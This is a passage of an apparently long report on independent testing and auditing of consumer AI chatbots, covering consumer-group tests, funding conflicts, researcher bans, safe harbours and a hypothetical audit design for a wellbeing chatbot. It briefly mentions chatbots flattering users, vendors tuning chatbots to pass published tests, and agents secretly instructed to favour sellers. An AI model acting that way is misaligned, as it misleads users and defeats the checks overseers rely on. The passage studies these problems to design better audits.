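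OpenAI said it got different results in its own testing with search enabled. Both sets of results could be accurate, since a chatbot's answers vary with its settings and from run to run. Testers should therefore record the settings and use the ones most people have. Which? kept text and video of each search in the 2025 test, so it could show the tools' answers even if nobody could reproduce them.

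The tests seem to have had little direct effect on the products. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft mostly replied that users should check sources or consult professionals, and none promised to correct a particular error. Unlike PIRG, Which? had no retailer or supplier that could withdraw the product. Its readers could choose another chatbot, but the best one available scored only 67% for accuracy.

### Common Sense Media's ratings and its work with OpenAI

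Common Sense Media, an American children's group, gives AI products risk ratings for parents. Testers posing as teenagers tried Character.AI, Nomi and Replika, and in April 2025 the group, working with a mental health laboratory at Stanford, rated social AI companions an unacceptable risk for anyone under 18. For the group's *AI Toys* (2026), testers used Grem, Bondu and Miko 3 with accounts set to ages six to 13, and the group again gave a rating of "Unacceptable". *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (Klein, 2026) reports that the group advises keeping the toys away from children under five and using "extreme caution" between six and 13.

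Common Sense Media judged AI toys as a category and objected mainly to features that encourage emotional attachment. A toy that refuses every question about knives could still do badly on that criterion. This is probably why Miko can quote PIRG in its favour while Common Sense Media tells parents to be wary of the same robot.

Common Sense Media has also worked with OpenAI since January 2024, when they announced a partnership to write AI guidelines for families and select family-friendly chatbots for OpenAI's store. Later that year they released a ChatGPT course for teachers. In January 2026 OpenAI pledged $10 million to their joint California ballot campaign. That money was for the campaign rather than the ratings, but Common Sense Media may not want to embarrass a company whose help it needs to pass a law.

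Common Sense Media says that expert reviewers produce its ratings and that product creators, funders, affiliates and partners do not influence them. Its record gives this some support, since in November 2025 it and the Stanford laboratory found ChatGPT unsafe for teenagers seeking mental health support. But they reached the same conclusion about Claude, Gemini and Meta AI, so the finding did not put OpenAI at a disadvantage to its competitors. A stronger test of independence would be to give the transcripts, with product names removed, to examiners with no ties to any of the companies and see whether they rank ChatGPT in the same place.

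### Who pays the testers

Each source of money influences a tester differently. Which? relies heavily on subscribers, who want to know which products to avoid, so their interests are close to those of other users. But they may be more willing to pay for alarming findings than for dull ones. Which? also earns money from companies that license its endorsements for their advertising. A company can't buy a good result this way, but Which? can earn these fees only from products it recommends.

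PIRG thanks its donors in its report and says they don't necessarily share its views. It also campaigns against AI toys, which gives it a reason to emphasise the worst conversations. But it also reported that Kumma and Miko 3 had improved, which is evidence that its campaigning didn't decide the findings. Grants can create a subtler problem by steering testers towards subjects that foundations care about. Children's safety attracts donors more easily than, say, bad advice about builders' deposits.

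Government money can support testing that neither subscribers nor donors would pay for. The German government founded the consumer organisation Stiftung Warentest in 1964 and for many years gave it grants to make up for the advertising it refused to carry. Government funding protects a tester from pressure by companies, but leaves it exposed to budget cuts and to pressure from ministers who want to promote a national AI industry. A fixed endowment would reduce those risks.

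Company partnerships are the hardest to reconcile with testing because the partner may also make the product being tested. Partners can give testers early access and technical help that subscribers can't. At a minimum, a tester should disclose the partnership beside the rating, where a parent choosing a chatbot will see it.

### Terms of service, bans and changing models

Asking a chatbot 15 questions about pensions is unlikely to get anyone into trouble, but testing for more serious harms often breaks the company's rules. OpenAI's terms forbid bypassing its safety measures or extracting answers automatically, and a tester who poses as a child has to lie about their age. An account that sends 300 messages about suicide may also appear to belong to someone in danger or someone trying to misuse the system. Companies have good reasons for these rules, but the rules rarely distinguish testers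 from attackers.

Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen after he showed that its image generator could produce near copies of film stills, then banned him again when he opened new accounts. He and the researcher Gary Marcus published the results in January 2024. A group that expects to be banned can open several accounts in advance, but doing so breaks another rule.

Donated data can cause disputes too. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers at New York University whose browser extension let volunteers share the advertisements they saw. Facebook cited its privacy obligations under an order from the Federal Trade Commission. Sam Levine, then at the commission, wrote to the company that the order didn't bar exceptions for good-faith research.

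A lawsuit can be expensive even if the tester wins, and the risk of one might lead a small charity to test something else. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 over reports about hate speech on its platform, alleging among other things that the group had broken its terms by collecting data. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, concluding that X wanted to punish the group for its speech, and X appealed.

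An honest test result can go out of date when the model changes. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact describes this problem in the title of its first chatbot benchmark report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. A company can say it has already fixed the fault, and the tester can't rerun the old version to check whether the fix was real. PIRG dealt with this by buying Alilo's bunny again a year later, which caught the company, but parents could still buy the bunny during that year.

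### Safe harbours and reports of flaws

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who follow certain rules. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues proposed that AI companies offer two, one legal and one technical. The legal one would commit a company not to sue researchers who test its system in good faith and disclose faults responsibly. The technical one would protect those researchers' accounts from suspension. The company could do this by letting universities or another trusted outsider decide who qualifies, or by giving banned researchers an explanation and an independent appeal.

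The technical safe harbour may matter more in practice than the legal one, because a company can end a study by closing an account, without the cost or bad publicity of a lawsuit. Both lose much of their value if the company alone decides who acted in good faith. A company also cannot waive other people's rights, such as those of a person whose private details appear in a donated conversation.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a way to report AI flaws. Researchers would use a standard form to describe the fault, the affected system and how to reproduce it. Companies would run disclosure programmes that covered more than security, with safe harbours for those who used them. A coordinating body would pass reports to every company that might be affected. At present, a researcher who found that the wellbeing chatbot plays down chest pain would probably report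 it only to the vendor, and other vendors' chatbots that use the same model would keep giving the same advice.

The main labs have adopted parts of this. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to some academic research on model safety after seeing a draft of the 2024 proposal. Anthropic has offered invited researchers up to $15,000 for a "universal" jailbreak, a way past a model's safeguards on many subjects. When Google launched a separate reward programme for AI flaws in October 2025, it excluded jailbreaks and harmful content and asked people to report those through the product. These programmes mostly suit security faults and deliberate attacks, and a chatbot that agrees with every complaint about a manager is neither of these.

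Google's reason was that problems with content need long-term work across many reports, whereas rewards suit a single flaw that engineers can fix. Criminals could also claim to be researchers, and a published jailbreak can help attackers before the company has a fix. These are good reasons to require researchers to tell the company privately before they publish, and to exclude the most dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons, but much weaker reasons to restrict tests of flattery or medical advice, since publishing a chatbot's bad answer about chest pain doesn't help attackers.

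### Compared with a commissioned audit

A commissioned auditor has better access than an outside tester. PIRG had to infer which model a toy used from a privacy policy, while METR could compare the public and private versions of a lab's report. An outside tester can show that a chatbot gave a dangerous answer but usually can't show whether the company knew, how many other users got the same answer, or who decided not to fix the fault.

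The outside tester is more independent of the company because a favourable finding won't win it the next contract. Wrongly failing a product is a bigger danger here, since bad news attracts readers and donors. Testers have some reason to avoid this error because a company that disputes a result can publish its own tests or sue for defamation, though it has no reason to dispute a false pass. Publishing full transcripts helps readers judge whether a tester has picked one strange reply from hundreds of sensible ones.

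An audit can take place before a product goes on sale, when faults are cheapest to fix and haven't hurt anyone. Consumer groups usually have to wait until they can buy the product, but they can then move faster than most auditors because they don't have to negotiate a contract, scope or redactions.

How much these tests change the product depends on who reads the results. An auditor can take a finding directly to the engineers, and a vendor may fix it quietly to get its certificate. PIRG had to persuade somebody with power over FoloToy. OpenAI could cut off the model and did so within a day, while Alilo kept selling its bunny for another year. For the wellbeing chatbot, that power would lie with the lab that supplies the model or the employers that pay for the subscriptions, so it would help if a consumer group that found a fault sent them the transcripts too.

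## How to design an audit whose beneficiary is the user

An audit designed for users would combine a commissioned auditor's access with a consumer group's independence. It would also give users a way to make the vendor act on a bad result.

Whoever designs such an audit has six decisions to make. Each option in the table prevents one failure and leaves another.

| Decision | Option | Failure it prevents | Failure it leaves |
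|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the auditor | A lottery among qualified firms | Vendors shopping for a lenient auditor | Influence over which firms qualify |
| | A public body | Vendors shopping for a lenient auditor | Political pressure and staff shortages |
| Who pays | All vendors, through a levy | Dependence on one client | Industry pressure on the fund |
| | Taxpayers | Dependence on the industry | Budget cuts |
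| Who sets the criteria | Independent experts | Tests too weak to find faults | Harms the experts don't think of |
| | User representatives with votes | Neglect of harms that only users bear | Representatives who differ from most users |
| What evidence counts | Test conversations | Reliance on the vendor's documents | Problems nobody thought to test |
| | Complaints and incident records | Blind spots in the tests | Harms users never notice |
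| Who reads the report | Users, without the vendor's approval | Suppressed findings | Reports that few people read |
| Who can compel a remedy | Large customers, by not buying | Findings the vendor ignores | Harms those customers don't mind |
| | Users, through a claim | Customers' indifference | Injuries users can't trace or prove |

### A common fund and a lottery

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that the leading AI companies each pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million, into a common fund. An independent non-profit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. The fund would select and pay the assessors, and no assessor could stay with one company beyond a set period.

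An assessor would then have no fee to lose from the company it examines, but it would still want the fund to choose it again. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, bring the founding members together and provide the initial funding. If those companies could persuade the fund to drop a strict assessor, the assessor would still lose work for being strict.

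Choosing by lottery among qualified assessors, as in the Gujarat trial, removes most of that power, but the fund still decides who qualifies. It could limit this remaining power by removing an assessor only when back-checks show serious errors, and by publishing its reasons.

A lottery also needs enough competent firms to draw from. If only two can judge conversations about suicide, a vendor will soon get to know both. A simple draw might send a data security specialist to assess medical advice, so the fund would need a separate lottery for each skill.

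### Public auditors and the people who write the tests

A government body that did the audit itself would have no client to lose. Stein and colleagues recommend this for the most safety-critical tests of advanced AI, especially those that need inside access to a model. They think private firms under public oversight could handle security audits and tests that need only ordinary access. They estimate that the public body might need hundreds of staff in a jurisdiction as large as the US or the EU.

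By that reasoning, private auditors could hold most of the test conversations with the wellbeing chatbot while a regulator rechecked some of their work. Stein and colleagues also suggest paying for audits with both public money and industry fees, which would make it harder for either a minister or the companies to underfund the auditors.

Writing the tests is a separate job from running them. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, compares four arrangements for writing them. A government institute that writes the tests itself is independent and can use classified information, but the work is expensive. If it brings in contractors, it gains their expertise but has more coordination to do. Outside groups funded by grants are more willing to experiment and can repeat each other's work, but there is less quality control. AI companies know their systems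 best and can write tests cheaply, but they have a conflict of interest.

Tests of advice about chest pain don't require classified information, so grants to doctors and patients' groups look like the best of these options for the wellbeing chatbot. A second group could check the tests' quality by trying them before the fund adopts them.

### Votes for users

Doctors can judge whether an answer about chest pain is safe, but they are less able to judge whether a monthly summary of team stress breaks a promise of confidentiality, because that depends on what employees thought the promise meant. Unions, patients' groups and consumer organisations could speak for employees here. Some already draft rules for AI. *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) is a model law written for three American advocacy groups, including the Consumer Federation of America.

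Seats on an audit board may not protect users if companies can outvote their representatives. The RMG Sustainability Council, which inspects clothing factories in Bangladesh, has an 18-member board with six seats each for brands, unions and manufacturers, according to the International Accord. On a simple majority vote, the brands and manufacturers could together outvote the unions 12 to six. The unions could still win when the brands sided with them on safety, but users might have no such ally on an AI audit board when the issue is flattery or dependence. A rule that no harm can be removed from the audit criteria unless most of the user representatives agree would protect users better than a simple majority vote.

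People who volunteer for such a board may worry more about AI than most users do. The board could correct for this by surveying ordinary users before it votes.

### How farmworkers help to monitor farms

The Fair Food Program has put farmworkers in this role since 2011. It began on tomato farms in Florida, where federal prosecutors had found cases of modern slavery, and now protects over 20,000 workers. The Fair Food Standards Council's *2024 State of the Program Report* (2025) describes how it works.

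An audit that serves the user depends on contracts that enforce its findings. In the Fair Food Program, the Coalition of Immokalee Workers, a farmworkers' organisation, has legally binding agreements with 14 large food retailers and other buyers. The buyers favour farms that follow the programme's code, pay a premium that goes into workers' wages, and must stop buying from any farm that the programme suspends. A suspended farm has to correct its violations and pass another audit before it can sell to these buyers again. It can't avoid this by hiring a more lenient auditor, because the Fair Food Standards Council is the programme's only monitor.

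The code reflects what workers knew about their own jobs. For example, it forbids supervisors from demanding overfilled buckets, a rule that matters to workers paid by the bucket and that an outside expert might well have missed.

Current and former farmworkers teach workers the code during paid hours. Workers can call investigators at any time, and farms may not retaliate. The council also makes announced and unannounced visits, during which it interviews at least half the workers present and checks payroll and housing records. Complaints and audits make up for each other's weaknesses, since workers may not realize that a problem is systematic, and new workers may not yet trust the complaint line.

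The council received over 4,000 complaints between November 2011 and September 2024. It confirmed violations in 32% of them and settled almost as many others by agreement without confirming a violation. It resolved 54% of cases within two weeks, but only about 43% in the 2023–24 season. The council says this is because recent complaints are less serious and need more negotiation.

Farms scored an average of 54 out of 100 for compliance when they joined and 91 in their tenth season. The programme has suspended farms eight times, but none since 2019. Confirmed complaints in the code's more serious category fell from 120 in 2014–15 to seven in 2023–24.

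The council is reporting on its own work, with no comparison group. The tenth-season average covers only farms that stayed that long, and the worst may have left. But the council also reports unflattering details, including that nearly a fifth of farms had systematic violations of the rules on cooperation in each of their first two years. For example, supervisors coached or intimidated workers before interviews. Coaching five chosen workers is easier than coaching half the workforce.

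### The audit that left out the building

In June 2012 TÜV Rheinland, the certifier in the breast implant cases, audited a clothing factory on one floor of Rana Plaza, a building in Bangladesh, through its Indian affiliate. A member of the Business Social Compliance Initiative, a scheme through which brands monitor their suppliers, had appointed TÜV Rheinland, according to The Daily Star's *Questions over German inspector's certification for Rana Plaza factory*. The building collapsed in April 2013 and killed 1,134 workers.

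According to OECD Watch, survivors and campaign groups filed a complaint in Germany alleging that the auditors had missed labour violations and described the building's construction as good. TÜV Rheinland answered in *Bangladesh* (2018) that construction defects were "not the subject of the audits". The German government office that handled the complaint accepted this in 2018. It also recommended discussing whether auditors should publish their reports and whether factory owners should pay for them, according to ECCHR's *German Ministry of Economic Affairs acknowledges need for reform of factory audits* (2018).

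TÜV Rheinland's answer may be correct, but it is no comfort to the people who worked there. The audit covered working conditions under a standard that brands had accepted, and the standard didn't require checking whether the floor would hold. Workers saw cracks in the walls the day before the collapse, and managers still ordered them back inside. A complaint line that could stop work might have saved them.

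After the collapse, brands and unions signed the Bangladesh Accord, a binding agreement under which engineers inspect factories for structural, electrical and fire hazards. The RMG Sustainability Council's *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026) covers 1,773 factories, where inspectors had found 156,325 faults by the end of June 2026 and verified that factories had corrected 81% of them. For fire alarms and sprinklers, factories had corrected little more than half of the faults.

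A vendor's claim that it has "addressed" a dangerous answer deserves a follow-up check, as factories' reports about boiler faults do. Factories reported that they had dealt with 73% of boiler faults, but inspectors had confirmed only 13%. Regular follow-up inspections began only in June 2025, so the gap doesn't show that factories lied. Of the 641 boilers with critical defects, inspectors had confirmed repairs to 51%, and the rest were shut down.

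Counts of repairs don't show how many injuries the Accord prevented. *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (Boudreau, 2022) gives stronger evidence on a narrower question. It describes a randomised trial in 84 Bangladeshi factories, run with the Alliance, a separate group of 29 clothing buyers. In half the factories, the buyers enforced a law requiring safety committees that included workers. Columbia Business School reports that the share of committees that had ever assessed risks rose from about 15% to nearly 60%.

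A safety index also improved by 0.14 standard deviations, and at factories with clinic records, the share of workers seeking care fell by about 15%. Boudreau found no loss of jobs or wages. But badly managed factories didn't improve, and after nine or ten months the overall difference in safety was no longer statistically significant. Giving workers a role probably helps most where managers can act on what workers tell them.

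### What chatbot users lack

Farmworkers share fields, buses and housing, and they had an organisation before they had a monitoring programme, whereas two users of the same chatbot may never meet. A worker can see a locked fire exit, but the employee with the tight chest may not know that the chatbot's advice was wrong. A vendor can also replace its model overnight, while buildings change slowly.

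The programme also had the advantage of a few buyers whose decisions could ruin a farm. Most people use general-purpose chatbots as individuals, and one person cancelling a subscription doesn't have that power. The wellbeing chatbot is an easier case because a few employers might provide most of its income, and some of their staff belong to unions.

An employer that buys a chatbot for its employees is a less reliable ally to them than a supermarket is to farmworkers. A supermarket that stops buying a grower's tomatoes is protecting workers from the grower's supervisors, but the employer may itself want a monthly summary that employees would consider a leak. Employees would therefore need the right to enforce the contract themselves, granted either by the contract or by law.

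Users are poorly protected if they have to rely on the auditor's goodwill after an accident. In August 2012 the Italian company RINA certified a factory in Karachi under SA8000, a labour standard, and a few weeks later a fire there killed about 260 people. RINA took part in mediation but refused to sign an agreement that would have paid the families, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Faulty Pakistan factory audit*.

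Some chatbot laws, including measures in Oregon and Washington, now let individuals sue providers for fixed damages, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). These suits are for breaking particular rules, so they would not by themselves make a vendor act on an auditor's finding.

### What a duty of loyalty would let an auditor test

Lawyers, trustees and some financial advisers are fiduciaries, which means they must put the interests of the people who rely on them ahead of their own. A lawyer, for example, may not steer a client towards a bad deal to earn a commission. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, argues that companies should accept a similar duty when they design chatbots to act like trusted advisers. A company funded by payday lenders would then have to disclose that funding when a user asked about loans.

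Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that the duty arises because the developer controls the system, users can't check it, and they come to rely on it over time. Presenting the product as acting for the user then amounts to a promise, whatever the terms of service say. The duty falls on whoever has the relevant control, so the vendor and the frontier lab could share it. Lange divides the duty into four parts, which an auditor could turn into questions about the wellbeing chatbot.

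| Duty | What the auditor would check |
|---|---|
| Loyalty | Whether return visits affect staff bonuses, the model's training or its instructions |
| Care | Whether the vendor looks for harms that build up over months, and acts when it finds them |
| Candour | Whether employees know what the employer receives, and hear about major changes in advance |
| Good faith | Whether the vendor records its reasons for major changes, and whether they serve users |

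Lange separates three kinds of measurement when judging a vendor's loyalty to its users. A vendor that tunes its chatbot to improve users' sleep has no conflict of interest. User satisfaction is a flawed guide, and relying on it becomes disloyal if the vendor knows it rewards flattery but doesn't correct for this because doing so would reduce use. Tuning the chatbot to increase visits or renewals is a conflict of interest from the start.

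If the audit held vendors to a trustee's duty, the auditor wouldn't have to prove that anyone was hurt. A trustee who puts a client's money into the trustee's own business has broken that duty even if the investment does well. This standard would help with flattery, where harm is slow and hard to trace. An auditor could fail a vendor for tying its product team's pay to the number of nightly conversations, without having to find an employee whose marriage had suffered from using the product.

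Auditors could also test for loyalty directly. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives the example of a shopping agent secretly instructed to favour certain sellers even when a lower price is available. If the wellbeing vendor had promised to reduce an employer's spending on counselling, the auditor could read the chatbot's instructions, then run 300 conversations with all of them in place and 300 with the commercial ones removed. If the chatbot made 290 referrals to counsellors without the commercial instructions and 240 with them, the difference would be far too large to put down to chance.

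Critics of similar proposals for online platforms, including the legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen, object that a company whose income depends on attention can't be loyal to the people whose attention it sells. They also fear that the label "fiduciary" would displace stronger regulation. Lange accepts part of this. Lange's version covers only assistants that people use over long periods and is meant to complement regulation. It would require a developer that can't separate its design decisions from its interest in engagement to stop the conflicted activity.

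The duty is therefore more useful as a source of audit criteria than as a guarantee. Lange's measures operate inside companies and don't give an injured user a legal claim, so somebody still has to enforce them. North Carolina legislators introduced a "Duty of Loyalty" bill in 2025, according to *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, Public Citizen's tracker of state bills.

### A full design for the wellbeing chatbot

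In this hypothetical design, 12 large employers agree with their staff's unions to buy wellbeing chatbots only from vendors that join a shared audit fund. Each vendor pays $2 per user per year, so the vendor in this example, which has 100,000 users, pays $200,000 a year.

User representatives from unions and patients' groups hold half the seats on the fund's board, and they may not take money from vendors or labs. Doctors, employers and vendors share the rest. The board sets the criteria, and a lottery picks the auditor.

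| Yearly work | Cost |
|---|---|
| 2,000 test conversations, at $30 each | $60,000 |
| Inspection of instructions, data flows, contracts and bonuses | $40,000 |
| Back-check of 400 conversations, at $30 each | $12,000 |
| Complaint line | $28,000 |
| Board, report and administration | $20,000 |
| **Total** | **$160,000** |

The remaining $40,000 helps to pay for audits of smaller vendors.

Of the test conversations, 600 involve medical warning signs, 600 involve suicide or another crisis, and 400 test for flattery and dependence, some of them over several weeks on the same account. Another 200 test confidentiality, and 200 involve anger or threats towards other people. The auditor uses accounts that look like ordinary employees' and doesn't tell the vendor when the tests will take place.

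Each group has its own pass mark. For medical warning signs, the chatbot may fail at most six of the 600. A chatbot with a true failure rate of 2% would pass less than 5% of the time. One with a true failure rate of 1% would still miss the pass mark about 39% of the time, so a vendor that wants to be fairly sure of passing has to get the rate down to about 0.5%.

The board would have to decide whether that is strict enough. If 1,000 of the vendor's users mention a warning sign in a year, a 2% failure rate means 20 bad answers.

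A second examiner, also drawn by lottery, rechecks 20% of the conversations. The examiner regrades 200 of the original transcripts without seeing the first auditor's marks, which shows whether the auditor was too lenient. The examiner then repeats another 200 conversations on the same version of the chatbot, which helps show whether the auditor invented or selected results. If the auditor reported a 2% failure rate and the repeats produced 10%, the gap would be hard to attribute to chance, which would normally move the second figure by only about two points. The auditor would have to explain the gap or leave the pool.

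If the vendor changes the underlying model, it pays $9,000 for another 300 conversations before moving everyone to the new version.

The vendor has 14 days to point out factual errors, and the fund publishes the report on day 30 with the vendor's reply attached. The vendor can't veto or edit the report. If the auditor finds an urgent danger, the fund tells employers and users within two days. The fund withholds only personal information, details that would help an attacker, and tests it plans to reuse.

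The full report follows *Audit Cards* (2025), a checklist that covers how the auditors were chosen, how much time they had and whether the company had paid them before. Few employees will read all of it, so the app displays a short version, such as "In tests, this chatbot failed to recommend urgent care in 24 of 600 conversations about medical warning signs. If you have chest pain, call an ambulance."

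An employee who suspects bad advice or a leak can call the complaint line without telling the employer. The fund decides within 14 days and can order the vendor to correct the fault, delete data or warn other users. It also adds the complaint to next year's tests. For a confirmed breach, the employee receives $1,000 without proving the size of the loss, and can still sue for more. The contracts name employees as intended beneficiaries, which gives them a better chance of enforcing the terms in court. Each vendor deposits $5 per user, or $500,000 in this case, to pay claims if it goes bankrupt.

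If the vendor ignores an order, the 12 employers stop adding users and don't renew. Some employees may depend on the chatbot, so the employers have to offer them a human counsellor before switching it off.

### Capture, gaming and cost

Vendors would pay for everything in this design, and they would probably try to influence the fund. They might lobby for a lower levy or offer user representatives well-paid jobs. No rule can prevent all of this, but a vendor would have to influence several groups to get a false pass, because the board, the auditor and the back-checker have different members and a lottery picks two of the three. Fixing the levy for five years and publishing every vote would make pressure easier to see.

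Vendors would also tune their chatbots to pass the tests. A vendor could add an instruction to recommend an ambulance whenever a user writes "tight chest", and the chatbot could still miss "an elephant sitting on me". The fund should write new conversations every year and repeat 100 old, published ones. If the chatbot failed one of the old conversations and ten of 100 new ones, the vendor had probably tuned it to the published ones. Complaints help too, because they come from situations that no examiner invented. But the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) cautions that building evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want remains very hard, and keeping the tests secret doesn't solve that.

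Cost is the objection with the most supporting evidence. Grier, Mahmood and Powell (2023), in *Anti-sweatshop activism and the safety-employment tradeoff*, estimated that the response to Rana Plaza left Bangladesh with 33.3% fewer clothing factories by 2016 and 28.3% fewer jobs in the industry by 2017 than it would otherwise have had. They compared Bangladesh with a weighted mix of other countries, so the estimate depends on how well that mix represents what would have happened in Bangladesh without the response. Boudreau found no job losses, but she studied safety committees, which are much cheaper than rebuilding a factory.

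A start-up with 5,000 users would pay a levy of $10,000, but a full audit of its chatbot would cost $160,000. The fund could instead give it a $60,000 audit limited to emergencies and confidentiality, and cover the remaining $50,000 from larger vendors' payments. The vendor in the example contributes $40,000 towards such gaps, so five vendors of its size could support four start-ups. Supporting many more start-ups would require a higher levy or public money. Some small vendors, including a few good ones, might still leave the market.

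### Privacy, disagreement and danger to others

Reading real chat logs could fill gaps in the tests, but it could also expose the secrets the audit is supposed to protect. Lange acknowledges that a duty to look for harm also gives the developer more power over users, because the developer has to watch them more closely. In this design, the auditor would read logs only from employees who had agreed, would do so on the vendor's secure system, and would take only counts away. The employer would never learn who had agreed, and the report would give no figures for groups of fewer than 50 people. Like donated logs, these logs would help the auditor find new problems but not estimate how common they are.

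Users will also disagree about what is good for them, and an audit could impose the board's taste on all of them. Erickson answers a similar objection by arguing that a fiduciary should advise people without acting as their moral authority. For example, a chatbot could give information about vaping and mention the risks.

The audit could follow the same principle by judging the chatbot against what the user asked for. A sympathetic reply would pass if an employee asked for sympathy, but the chatbot would fail if it approved of everything when the employee asked "was I wrong?" The board would set fixed minimum standards only for emergencies, confidentiality and a few other serious matters, on which users are less likely to disagree.

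The hardest conflict arises when protecting the user might endanger somebody else. For example, an employee might tell the chatbot about a plan to attack a manager. A chatbot that was completely loyal to the employee would stay silent. Few people would defend that, and *AI Agents and the Law* makes an exception to loyalty for actions that break the law. But the vendor would be tempted to report too much, since it would get more blame for missing an attack than for reporting someone who was only angry.

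Suppose ten of the 100,000 users make a serious threat in a year, and an automatic detector catches all ten but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag about 1,000 people who meant no harm, or 100 for every real threat. If the vendor passed every alert to the employer, many employees would suffer for a bad joke or an angry message, and others would stop confiding in the chatbot.

The board should define a narrow exception, such as a specific and credible threat to somebody's life. The app should explain this exception before the first conversation. A trained person would review each alert and, if it met the definition, contact the emergency services rather than the employer. The 200 test conversations about anger and threats would include some that meet the definition and some that don't, so a vendor could fail the audit for reporting a harmless employee or for missing a dangerous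 one.
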